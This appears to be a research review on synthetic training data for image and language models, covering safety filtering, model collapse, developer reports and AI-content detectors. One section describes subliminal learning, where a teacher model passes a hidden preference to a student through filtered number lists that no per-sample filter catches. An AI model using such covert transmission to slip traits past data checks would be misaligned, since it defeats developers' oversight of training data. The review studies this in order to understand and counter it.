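The 23.1% for real photographs should be compared with the 16.6% for synthetic pictures, because both sets were filtered with LlavaGuard alone. The smaller number of photographs can't explain the difference, since an even smaller synthetic set gave 15.3%. One possible explanation is that the student also benefited from filtering by the companies behind FLUX and Midjourney, which may have removed unsafe material or blocked requests for it. Captions and subjects also differed between the two sets. The result therefore doesn't prove that photographs are riskier in general, but it does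 show that unsafe outputs also remain after training on filtered photographs.

The classifiers also disagreed much more about synthetic pictures than about photographs. The strictest flagged 12.8% of the synthetic pictures and the most lenient 1.2%, compared with 3.4% and 0.9% of the photographs. This is a problem for filtering a generator's output, because the choice of classifier has a large effect on what remains.

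Changing the text encoder, the network that turns prompts into numbers, worked better than adding classifiers. With an encoder trained to suppress unsafe content and LlavaGuard as the only filter, unsafe outputs fell to 9.6%. But when Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labelled safe, unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that fine-tuning made the model more capable and realistic, which also made its unsafe pictures more recognisable.

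A classifier can therefore control which examples a student model is trained on, but not what the model learns from them. The same probably holds for filters that target quality. Removing every image of a malformed hand from a training set should make malformed hands rarer in the student's output, but a model that hasn't learned the structure of hands will still produce some.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

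A teacher can also influence a student through samples that look entirely unrelated to the trait in question. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they repeated with open language models:

1. Instruct the teacher to love cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
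2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often answers that it is the cat. No filter that checks each training answer for mentions of cats could have prevented this, because none of those answers mentioned cats.

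Cloud and colleagues saw the effect when teacher and student shared a starting model, and a short calculation suggests why that matters. Suppose that both start from parameters θ₀ and that the teacher has since moved a small distance δ. Let J describe how the output for some input changes with the parameters. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jδ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is

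Δθ = η · JᵀJδ,

where η is the learning rate. The part of this step that points towards the teacher is proportional to

δ · Δθ = η · ‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the input, the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, doesn't get any closer. If the two models start from different parameters, there is no such guarantee. Nor does the calculation guarantee that a love of cats comes along, because the student can only pick up changes that affect the numbers.

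Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. It depended on LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices,

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA.

The rank r limits the number of independent directions in which the weights can change, and α scales the change. The effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, but there was no effect for dolphins at any rank. The effect weakened at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. They suggest that at some ranks, the easiest way for the adapter to reproduce the teacher's numbers is a change that also reproduces the teacher's preference.

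The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to 50% when fine-tuning and testing used the same system prompt. When the test had no system prompt, the share was 13%. The effect appeared in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

The paper's title slightly overstates this evidence. Cloud and colleagues also found that the effect occurred reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of that procedure. Even an effect confined to LoRA would still matter, because LoRA is so widely used.

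Nief and colleagues report that another group removed the effect by ignoring tokens on which the teacher and student made different predictions during fine-tuning. This is a kind of filter, but it requires both models, not just the data. All these experiments used language models, so it remains open whether image generators pass on traits in this way.

### When the student's output returns to the teacher

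A student model's output may reach the web, where the next version of its teacher can train on it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents such systems as networks, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. A source is stable if it never retrains, as with real data or a teacher trained only once, on real data. All other models retrain in every round on new samples from the sources that point to them.

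Wu and colleagues say that a model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same number of real samples. They prove that whether a model collapses depends only on the arrows. A model is cut off if no path leads to it from any stable source. Every cut-off model collapses, and so does every model reachable from one. The errors of all other models stay bounded. The proof covers linear regression and, for large samples, a broad class of standard statistical estimators.

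A model that never sees real data can therefore be safe, if everything upstream of it is stable. More surprisingly, a model can collapse even if most of its training data are real. Suppose that a tenth of its data comes from a cut-off model that retrains on its own output. After t rounds, the cut-off model's mean has an expected squared error of about tσ²/n. A tenth of the error itself, and so a hundredth of its square, carries over to the first model. If both train on n samples, its error relative to real data is

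1 + 0.01 · t.

This grows without limit, but it takes 100 rounds to double. A developer would hardly notice such a collapse.

Other networks deteriorate much faster. Wu and colleagues simulated five regression models, each with five coefficients, using 1,000 samples for each arrow in the network. The first model was a stable teacher, and the others learned from it directly or through one another. Over 50 rounds, no model's squared error exceeded five times that of a model trained on real data. When they added a single arrow from one student back to the teacher, all five errors grew roughly linearly, and the largest exceeded 80 times the error of the model trained on real data.

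The added arrow makes the teacher retrain only on its student's output, so it gradually loses what it had learned from real data. If the teacher also received real data in every round, every model would have a path from a stable source, and by the theorem none would collapse. The practical lesson is to keep real data in the teacher's training set, which is easier than making sure that no student's output ever returns to it.

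GANs trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per arrow, behaved similarly. FID relative to the benchmark fell and then levelled off in the stable network, but rose with the extra arrow. The agreement is encouraging because the theorem doesn't cover this case, but it comes from only two small datasets.

### Four generators that share their pictures

In the networks that Wei and colleagues studied, every model also has its own real data. Each model multiplies the errors that reach it through synthetic data by some factor β. In the theorem of Bertrand and colleagues, a single model in a loop is certain to be stable only if its factor is below 1. For two models that train on each other's output, the corresponding condition is

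β₁ · β₂ < 1.

A model with a factor of 1.5 has no guarantee of stability on its own. If its partner has a factor of 0.5, the product is 0.75 and errors die out, but if the partner's factor is 0.8, the product is 1.2 and neither model has a guarantee. In larger networks, the same test of whether the product is below 1 applies to every closed path, with each factor multiplied by the weight of the connection, but passing it on every path doesn't guarantee stability.

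Wei and colleagues calculated the exact share of synthetic data up to which a simple linear system of four models, one of them especially sensitive to errors, remains stable. The limit was 56% when each model was isolated in its own loop. In three connected layouts it was between 83% and 86%, because the sensitive model received less of its own output. In simulations with two-dimensional data, however, connections let an unstable GAN make the other models worse when it was part of the strongest closed paths.

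The main experiment used two diffusion models and two flow-matching models (a closely related design) on CIFAR-10. In each round, every model generated 10,000 pictures and was fine-tuned on a mixture of 10,000 real and synthetic ones. FID worsened in all four layouts as the synthetic share rose, at a rate that depended on the layout and the model. Most results come from single runs, so small differences between layouts are hard to interpret.

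The same study also measured diversity, but in an unusual sense: how far the models' average outputs differ from each other. One model had real pictures of all ten classes, and the other three only had two or three classes each. If connections are symmetric and every model reproduces its training mix exactly, then

diversity of outputs ≤ diversity of real data / (1 + λμ₂)².

Here λ is the amount of synthetic data per unit of real data (not the sampling bias of earlier sections), and μ₂ measures how well connected the network is. If four models share their output equally, μ₂ is 1, and the differences between them shrink to a quarter when half of each training set is synthetic. With the same share of synthetic data but weak connections (μ₂ = 0.1), 83% of the differences remain in the slowest case. The CIFAR-10 models also became more similar when they used more synthetic data or had more connections.

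An individual model's output may become more varied even as the four models become more alike. For example, a generator that began with only cats and deer may learn to draw ships from neighbouring models' pictures. The growing similarity is still harmful for someone who wants several distinct generators.

### Several small models or one large one

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several different models resist knowledge collapse better than one. They divided a fixed 0.8 million tokens of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same small language model. After each round they pooled everything the models had written, shuffled it and divided it up again. They ran ten rounds with OPT-125M, which Shumailov and colleagues had used, and repeated them with GPT-2, which is about the same size.

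A single model did best at first because it trained on all the real text rather than a share of it. Its perplexity on real articles, averaged over all rounds so far, was the lowest through round three with OPT-125M and through round two with GPT-2. Over the full ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest average. Groups of sixteen started badly but improved in later rounds, and with versions of about 350 million parameters they had the lowest ten-round average. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round narrowed the differences but did not change the pattern much.

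The design changes two things at once. The sixteen models differ from one another, and each trains on only a sixteenth of the text, so it takes far fewer steps on flawed material in each round. Hodel and West acknowledge that training on less data helps once the data are poor, though in their additional tests the amount of data didn't explain the whole effect. A cleaner comparison paired OPT-125M with GPT-2 and gave every model the same amount of text. Each model had lower perplexity with a partner of the other kind than with a copy of itself. This is evidence that differences between models help, though only for pairs.

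Perplexity doesn't measure the variety of what the models write. The closest evidence is the spread of the perplexities that the models assign to the original articles. This spread was wider in groups with more models, but it narrowed in every group over ten rounds. Some of the narrowing may be due to beam search, which all the main runs used and which strongly favours predictable text, rather than to the number of models.

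All three network studies fix in advance which model learns from which, and retrain all models at the same time. On the web, nobody knows the connections, a few popular generators supply much of the material, and people choose which outputs to post. That choice filters the outputs and shifts them towards popular kinds of picture, as Ferbach and colleagues describe. People also keep producing new photographs and text, which the simulations either leave out or supply from a fixed collection. Since nearly every large model trains on some of this real material, few are likely to be cut off in the sense of Wu and colleagues. But their theorem assumes that training on unlimited samples would recover the source exactly, so its bound on error does not apply to generators that all favour typical pictures.

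## What developers report about synthetic data in their training sets

Companies that build large image generators usually start with hundreds of millions or billions of pictures, mostly from the web, including some already made by generators. They then decide which pictures to remove and whether to add generated ones of their own. Many of their technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe these decisions.

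### Removing generated pictures from web data

Tencent began with more than ten billion pictures for HunyuanImage 3.0 and kept fewer than 45% of them. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) lists a detector for AI-generated images among the filters. Tencent also dropped every picture from sources with a high proportion of generated material. Tencent's stated reason is that generated pictures distort the natural distribution of the data and make training converge less well.

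Dropping whole sources makes sense when detectors are unreliable. *Test-Time Curriculum for Open-Set AIGC Detection* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark test in which existing detectors averaged between 50%, no better than guessing, and 88%. Suppose a detector flags 80% of generated pictures and 10% of real ones. It will be wrong about many individual pictures, but it will flag about 45% of a source that is half generated and 10% of a source with no generated pictures. With a thousand pictures from each, the two sources are easy to tell apart. Dropping the mixed source also discards its real pictures.

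Alibaba also trained a classifier to remove generated pictures. *Z-Image* (2025) warns that training on the output of proprietary models risks a closed feedback loop in which errors accumulate and data become more alike. Alibaba says it trained Z-Image on "purely real-world data", for about $628,000 in computing. The result shows that a strong generator can be trained without another generator's pictures, but not whether such pictures would have harmed it, because there is no version of Z-Image trained with them for comparison.

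*LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, makes the most specific claim of harm. It says that even a small share of generated pictures in the training data gave the output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. Training converged faster at first, but the model settled early into a narrow range and could not become as realistic in later fine-tuning. The introduction says that Meituan excluded all generated pictures until fine-tuning, but a later passage describes adding some for rare concepts and styles during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The introduction may be referring only to generated pictures collected unknowingly from the web.

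Meituan used a detector again in reinforcement learning, giving the generator a higher reward for pictures that the detector classified as real. This probably makes LongCat-Image's pictures harder to detect when they appear in other developers' web data.

*MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection that shrank from about five billion pictures to three billion after its developer, MOSI.AI, removed duplicates and generated pictures. The report doesn't give the number of generated pictures removed. MOSI.AI removed nothing else at this stage. Pictures with blurry faces, watermarks or compression damage stayed in, and their captions mentioned these flaws so that the model could learn what they are called instead of treating them as normal.

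MOSI.AI supported this choice with a comparison run, which is rare in such reports. It trained two small models for the same number of steps, one on 1.18 billion pictures and the other on the 43% of them that passed extra rules for properties such as size, brightness, colour and watermarks. The model trained on the smaller set scored lower on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects in the requested arrangement (0.62 against 0.65), and much lower on legible text (0.12 against 0.52). One likely reason is that the rules rejected very bright pictures and pictures with little detail, which would include many documents and slides. The test used one run per data set and did not examine the removal of generated pictures, but it suggests that a plausible quality filter can remove a whole kind of picture.

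### Pictures drawn by a layout program

In these reports, "synthetic data" can also mean images made by ordinary rendering software rather than a generative model. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), also from Alibaba, puts the synthetic share of its data at about 5%, all of it made this way. The software prints text on plain backgrounds, places it on paper or boards within a larger scene, or fills in templates for slides and user interfaces. The aim was to show the model characters, especially Chinese ones, that seldom appear in photographs. If the software cannot draw every character in a paragraph, it discards the whole paragraph.

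The Qwen team left out pictures generated by other AI models because of their artefacts, distorted text and biases. However, none of the seven filtering stages it describes includes an AI-image detector, so some generated pictures from the web may have stayed in the training set.

Images of text made with rendering software cannot pass on an earlier generator's mistakes, because the letter shapes come from font files, which contain information the generator lacked. Training on these images can still shift a model's output away from the distribution of real images. Meituan used more than ten million of them and found that they made the text more accurate but the pictures less harmonious overall. It therefore monitored the model's accuracy on each character during training, showed fewer synthetic examples of characters the model had learned, and used no synthetic examples in the last stage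 of pretraining.

*Mage-Flow* (2026) describes a similar supplement with varied fonts, layouts and languages. These pictures had to pass the same filters as the rest of the collection, which totals about 1.3 billion captioned pictures.

### Adding generated pictures on purpose

Other developers deliberately train on the output of generators. *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek model whose pretraining set contained as many synthetic pictures as real ones. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used pictures from Z-Image. *BLIP3-o* (2025), from Salesforce, describes a small training set made with OpenAI's GPT-4o to correct particular weaknesses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA-Image*, kept synthetic pictures to a minimum and used them only in fine-tuning.

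| Model | Stage | Synthetic pictures added | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | Pretraining | About 72 million, half of the pictures | More stable and attractive output than noisy real data gave |
| Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation | Mid-training | About 48 million of 374 million | None given in its data section |
| LongCat-Image | Mid-training | A "low ratio" | Rare concepts and styles |
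| LongCat-Image | Fine-tuning | Part of a set of several hundred thousand | Faster learning of human preferences |
| BLIP3-o | Fine-tuning | About 60,000 | Gestures, common objects, landmarks and simple text |
| LLaDA-Image | Fine-tuning | About 2% of 220 million samples | Mainly text in pictures |

Models learn much of their style in the last stages of training, so the percentage of synthetic pictures in the whole training set is a poor measure of their influence. LLaDA-Image's data are 98% real overall, but up to 30% of its fine-tuning data may be synthetic. The larger BLIP3-o model adapted quickly to GPT-4o's style, even though it had about 900 pretraining pictures for each picture from GPT-4o.

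DeepSeek, Meituan and LLaDA-Image's developers all observed that synthetic pictures speed up convergence early in training. DeepSeek took this as a benefit, but the other two believe that the model ends up producing less realistic pictures. Both views fit the experiments on sampling bias, because a narrower distribution is easier to learn and a model that learns it well produces a narrower range of pictures.

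LLaDA-Image's developers also write that they did not try to compare data mixtures exhaustively, so their view is better treated as an informed opinion than as a measured result.

### From prompts to a finished collection

The fullest account of a pipeline comes from Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*. They work at Jasper Research and built an open collection for training text-to-image models, mostly from existing web collections with 2.9 billion captioned pictures. For the synthetic part and the final set they proceeded as follows:

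1. Take prompts from machine-written captions of the collected pictures and from a public list of prompts.
2. Have a small language model, Qwen3-4B, expand the prompts and leave out unsafe content.
3. Have three generators draw 14.3 million pictures: 6.2 million from Z-Image, 4.5 million from FLUX.1-schnell and 3.6 million from FLUX.2-klein-4B. Their licences allow others to train on the output.
4. Merge these with the real pictures. The two largest web collections first go through filters for size and aesthetic score, which leave about 91 million of their pictures. After the removal of duplicates within each source, the merged pool holds 121.1 million.
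5. Remove any picture that one of three safety classifiers flags, along with pictures that a safety review of the largest web collection had already withdrawn. This leaves 118.6 million.
6. Remove duplicates across sources, including cropped, mirrored and recoloured copies. This leaves 111.5 million.
7. Remove small pictures, pictures from stock-photo sites and pictures with watermarks. This leaves 103.8 million, of which 13.8 million are generated.

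After filtering, 2.2% of the pictures from LAION, the largest web collection, remained in the final set, compared with about 96% of the generated pictures. Aubin and colleagues list no filter for the generated pictures that checks whether a picture matches its prompt or whether a hand has five fingers.

This is much less strict than the selection in the theory of filtering. A filter that accepts 96% of its candidates can add at most log₂(1/0.96), or about 0.06 bits, per accepted picture, compared with 3.3 bits for one that accepts a tenth. Almost everything a new model learns from MONET's generated pictures therefore comes from the three generators and the prompts. Taking prompts from captions of collected pictures helps to preserve the range of subjects, but anything the captions leave out depends on the generator.

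Aubin and colleagues report that moderate amounts of synthetic data improved the match between pictures and text. If Alibaba's account is right, Z-Image learned from real pictures, so it is the only model between those pictures and a model trained on its output. DeepSeek does not name the generator of the 72 million synthetic pictures used to train Janus-Pro, so readers cannot tell how many models separate Janus-Pro from the real pictures behind them.

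### Generators that learn from their own scored pictures

Developers now routinely end training with the original proposal, in which a classifier judges a generator's output and the generator learns from the result. They call this reinforcement learning and usually don't count the generated pictures as training data. A model with a training set of real pictures can therefore still have learned from its own output.

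NVIDIA's version works like this. The generator draws 32 candidates for each of 48 prompts. A model that can read both pictures and text scores each candidate, and the reward is

R = 0.7 · (match with the prompt) + 0.3 · (technical quality).

As in the LOOP method, training then compares each reward with the others for the same prompt. It makes pictures with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. After 200 rounds, the generator has produced about 307,000 pictures.

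NVIDIA discards a prompt if all its candidates score about the same, because the model can't learn anything from them. This happened more often as training went on, until NVIDIA switched to harder prompts. The pattern fits Ferbach and colleagues' theorem on repeated selection, in which the gain depends on how much the rewards still vary. Equal scores don't prove that the pictures look alike, but neither part of this reward would prevent them from becoming alike.

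Meituan also had people rate generated images from 1 to 5, with six candidates per prompt. Training favoured images rated 4 or 5 over those rated 1 or 2. The company also released the version from before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning because, it says, that version adapts more easily and avoids the mode collapse or rigidity that aggressive tuning can cause.

### Synthetic captions for real pictures

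Developers who reject synthetic pictures still use synthetic captions on a large scale. The text that comes with web pictures is often short, wrong or missing, so a model writes new captions. In MONET, captioning took 79% of about 175,000 hours of GPU time, while generating 14.3 million pictures took 2% to 3%.

The risk is different because a text-to-image generator learns to produce pictures from captions and not the reverse. Write x for a picture and c for its caption. The overall distribution of the training pictures is

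p(x) = Σ p(c) · p(x | c),

where the sum runs over all captions. Rewriting the captions changes both factors on the right, but p(x) stays the same because no picture enters or leaves the set. The variety of the pictures is therefore safe, at least as long as people prompt the model with a similar range of captions.

Synthetic captions can leave out the names of things shown in the pictures. If the captioning model calls every heron "a grey bird standing in water", the generator cannot learn what the word "heron" means, even though the training set still contains pictures of herons. The Qwen team saw this problem with plant names and cartoon characters, and kept some of the original web captions because they contain such names. When an image has both an original and a synthetic caption, MOSI.AI uses the original a fifth of the time.

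Aubin and colleagues used four captioning models because relying on one narrows the range of phrasing and can make a generator worse at handling unfamiliar prompts. BLIP3-o's developers mixed captions of about 120 tokens with captions of about 20 so that their model could also handle short prompts.

Tencent has the strictest check. One program reads any text in the picture, and another identifies people, landmarks, brands and artworks. The captioning model receives both results, and a picture enters the training set only if its caption agrees with them.

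Image editing models need pairs of pictures to train on, and even Alibaba used generated ones for this. Specialised models made several edited versions of a picture, and every ordered pair of versions, original included, became a training example. One photograph with five edited versions gives 30 pairs. In five of them, the model starts from an edited picture and has to produce the original photograph. As with synthetic captions, the flaws are in the input and the model learns to produce something real. In the other 25 pairs, the target is itself synthetic, so "purely real-world data" does not accurately describe the editing model's training set.

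### Rewritten and generated text in language models

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled study of synthetic text, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 language models on web text, web text rephrased by another model, textbook-style text written by a model, or mixtures of these.

Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text. But with a large total amount of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster. The best share of rephrased text depended on model size and the amount of data, and tended towards about 30%. Training on textbook-style text alone gave a clearly higher loss on many kinds of text, especially with little data. Generating the text with a model larger than about eight billion parameters did not reliably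 produce better training data.

Kang and colleagues also found no sign of collapse with rephrased text at any foreseeable scale, but mixtures with textbook-style text showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. A plausible reason is that a rephrased article takes its facts from a real article, much as a synthetic caption describes a real picture. A generated textbook depends much more on what the model that produced it has learned, including that model's tendencies. These results cover a single round of training, not repeated rounds in which models train on earlier models' output.

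Developers of language models are more open to synthetic data than most image developers. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training mixture of 40% synthetic text and 15% rewritten web text. Microsoft used programs to run and test the synthetic code. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI compared repeating text with rephrasing it. A model trained on the same text ten times answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rephrasings answered 28.9%. Moonshot AI also checked that the rephrased passages kept the meaning of the originals.

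Synthetic text can also make test results unreliable, because the model that generated it may have reworded a test question from its own training data. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on a language model by Meituan, describes a separate check for this. Meituan removed web pages and code that shared any run of 13 tokens with a test. A paraphrase can avoid such a match, so for synthetic text Meituan used a score for similarity in meaning. It discarded text that scored above 0.9 against a test question, and text that scored between 0.7 and 0.9 if it also shared much of the question's wording. This protects the test results but doesn't show whether the remaining text is true or varied.

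### Commercial success and laboratory collapse

These developers collect real data for each model instead of following the replace rule. They also choose the prompts for generated pictures and remove material they don't want. The success of their models is therefore consistent with the results of the loop experiments. Their training more closely resembles that of a student model that learns once from a teacher model while also training on real data.

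A simple calculation shows how much the mixture matters. If a share p of the training set is real and the generated part has the same mean but only a fraction λ of the variance, the variance of the whole set is

p + (1 − p)λ

times the true value. Common guidance settings correspond to a λ of about 0.14. With 13% generated pictures, roughly the share in MONET and in NVIDIA's set, the mixture would keep 89% of the variance. With half, as in Janus-Pro, it would keep 57%. Real pictures are not Gaussian and developers may use weaker guidance, so the figures are only illustrative. They do suggest that a loss at the lower share would be easy to miss without measuring variety.

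The usual benchmarks do not measure loss of variety. GenEval and DPG-Bench, which many of these developers use, test whether a picture follows its prompt, so a generator that drew the same golden retriever for every request for a dog could get full marks. BLIP3-o's developers also measured FID against MJHQ-30k, a collection of pictures from Midjourney. They trained partly on Midjourney's pictures, which could improve that score by making the model's output more like Midjourney's. One benchmark in MOSI.AI's filtering test includes a diversity score, but MOSI.AI reports only the overall result and the score for text.

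Most of the claimed gains also lack a suitable comparison. Janus-Pro's smaller version scored 0.73 on GenEval, against 0.61 for its predecessor of about the same size, but DeepSeek had also changed the training schedule and the other training data when it added synthetic pictures. Salesforce concludes that its model, BLIP3-o, learns better from generated pictures than from real ones, but the benchmark results compare BLIP3-o with other models, not with a copy tuned on 60,000 photographs of the same subjects.

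Developers usually publish a report when they release a model they are proud of. They would seldom release a model that synthetic data had spoiled, so the published accounts probably make the practice look safer than it is. Meituan's "plastic" texture is one of the few failures on record, and the passage describing it doesn't give the share of generated pictures or the size of the effect.

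## How much generated material is on the web, and whether detectors can remove it

Training data collected from the web now includes some generated material. Researchers have measured how much of the web's text comes from AI, but there is much less evidence on images.

### AI-written text

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the public web, taken between January 2021 and July 2026 by the nonprofit archive Common Crawl. Open Pangram, a language model fine-tuned to detect AI text, scored each page from 0 (written by a person) to 1 (written by AI), and the study counted every page that scored at least 0.2. In July 2026, these made up 10% of all pages and 35% of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

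The second figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable publication date. News sites and blogs probably date their pages more often than shops do, so the pages with dates may not be typical of new pages.

False alarms seem to be rare, since Open Pangram flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. The Pew Research Center, which carried out the study, also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector from the company behind Open Pangram. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but most of that agreement was on pages that are obviously human. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged equally many pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 5% of all pages and that both flagged the same page in only about 3% of cases. Such disagreements can cancel out in an estimate of the total, but they matter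 for removing AI text, which requires a decision about each page.

An independent estimate is much higher. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put the share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text at 24% in August 2026, across all languages. They analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages with Open Pangram and, for English, a second detector, and they corrected for both detectors' errors. If a detector catches a share s of the AI-written pages and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the true share θ follows from the flagged share:

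θ = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

The share of human-written text a detector wrongly flags (f) can be estimated from pages published before 2022, and the share of AI-written text it catches (s) from test texts of known origin. Both rates vary a lot. Binoculars caught only 15% of AI-written text in languages other than English, so Visokay and colleagues used it for English alone.

This correction probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 10% and 24%. To do so with f at 1%, Open Pangram would have to miss more than 60% of AI-written pages. Language can't explain the gap either, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. The choice of pages may also matter, since Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages, while Pew describes no such limit.

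Two other studies looked only at new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English-language websites by the month the Internet Archive first saved them. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran three detectors on new articles.

| Study | Material | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages online in July 2026 | 10% |
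| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages online in August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, early 2025 to early 2026 | About 50%, counting only mainly AI-written ones |

Graphite's figure has been flat since early 2025, but the generated share of the whole web can keep rising for years as new pages are added to old ones. Visokay and colleagues estimate that this share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

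AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with links from many well-linked sites. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the least central group. A developer who collects only from well-linked sites gets less AI text, but also loses the sites of dog-walking services, rabbit breeders and local clubs that make up much of the web's variety.

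The most relevant result on variety comes from Dolezal and colleagues, who turned each text into a vector that represents its meaning and found that AI-written pages were on average 33% more similar to one another than other pages were. Similarity within their monthly samples also rose with the share of AI text, but any two things that grew over the same three years would be correlated. The direct comparison between AI-written and other pages is better evidence, although AI-written pages may be more similar simply because they cover fewer subjects. The researchers found no significant sign that writing styles had become more uniform or that factual errors had become more common.

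### Generated pictures in image collections

There is no similar estimate for pictures. In April 2026, Dolezal and colleagues were still calling for studies of this kind.

LAION-5B, LAION's largest open collection of web images, has some protection from generated images because of its age. *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?* (2022) mentions that Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B, a subset of LAION-5B. That subset therefore can't contain Stable Diffusion's images, only those of earlier and much less widely used generators. To study future contamination, the paper had to simulate it, by generating 1,400 images for each ImageNet class.

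Newer collections are more exposed to generated material. For *MIRAGE* (Xia, Lin and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators checked 15,000 pictures from LAION's data and two large websites. The study kept a picture only if three annotators and the original label agreed, which left 8,465 real pictures and 3,094 generated ones. This shows that generated pictures circulate among ordinary ones, but the ratio is weak evidence of how common they are, because all the pictures already had a label from their source and the doubtful ones were dropped. Developers could work out how common generated material is from their own filtering records, but MOSI.AI, for one, did not publish the number of items it removed.

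### How an AI-image detector works

Most AI-image detectors examine small sections of a picture at full size, because shrinking the picture can erase the finest traces left by the generator. A neural network turns each section into a list of features, and a final layer turns these into a score. If the score is above a threshold, often 0.5, the detector classifies the picture as generated.

Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, describe several ways to detect generated images. Some detectors look for the unusual relations between neighbouring pixels that many generators leave when they enlarge a small internal image to full size. Others compress an image with a diffusion model's autoencoder, rebuild it, and compare the result with the original. The match is usually closer for generated images than for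 photographs, presumably because a similar decoder made them. Other detectors learn the relevant features from labelled examples. One can also ask a large model that processes both images and text whether an image is real.

If all the real pictures in a detector's training set are JPEG files and the generated ones are not, the detector may learn to recognise JPEG compression instead of signs that an image was generated. In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) tested how sensitive six detectors were to ordinary image processing and found that it strongly affected several leading ones.

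### Tests on new generators, processed files and screenshots

Detectors work best on images from the generators used to train them. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) reports on five detectors that were at least 93% accurate on images from ProGAN, an older GAN that researchers often use to train detectors. Their accuracy was between 55% and 94% on R3GAN, a newer GAN, and between 26% and 48% on one type of face swap, which is worse than random guessing.

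*Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing detectors on images from 19 recent generators, including Midjourney v7 and FLUX.2. Their accuracy ranged from 50% to 72%. Updating two of the detectors with fewer than 300 pictures per generator, along with real pictures and generated ones that fact-checkers had identified, raised their accuracy to 89% and 92%.

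The updated detectors had been trained on pictures from all 19 generators, so these scores measure how quickly a detector can catch up, not how well it will handle the next release. Pantsios and colleagues also simulated a year of updates. Updating one detector with material from up to March 2025 raised its accuracy on FLUX.2, released that November, by 26 percentage points. This is encouraging, but most generators had only 31 test pictures.

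Sometimes a detector ranks pictures well but has the wrong threshold. The usual measure of ranking is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 means guessing. One detector in this test had an AUC of 0.90 but an accuracy of 65%. A better threshold would help, but choosing one requires labelled pictures from the new generators.

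In some tests, processing pictures hurts detectors' performance more than unfamiliar generators do. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) used 42 generators to make pictures from descriptions of real photographs, so that a detector could not rely on differences in subject. They then applied up to five changes in a row, such as blur, noise and repeated compression, to real and generated pictures. On the hardest processed set, the best existing conventional detector had an AUC of 0.550. The best detector retrained on their data reached 0.752, although its training had left out some kinds of processing used in the test. Repeated compression made detection worse even at its mildest setting.

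Detectors also perform poorly on pictures that contain a lot of text. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 20,000 screenshots, documents and news pages in 28 languages, half of them generated. No detector got more than 80% right, and most mistook generated pictures for real ones. DFFreq, for example, recognised 99.6% of the real pictures but only 32% of the generated ones. It classified every picture as real after JPEG compression, but about 99% as generated when the pictures had added noise instead. If it were used to filter training data, it would keep everything or discard almost everything, depending on how a website had processed its files.

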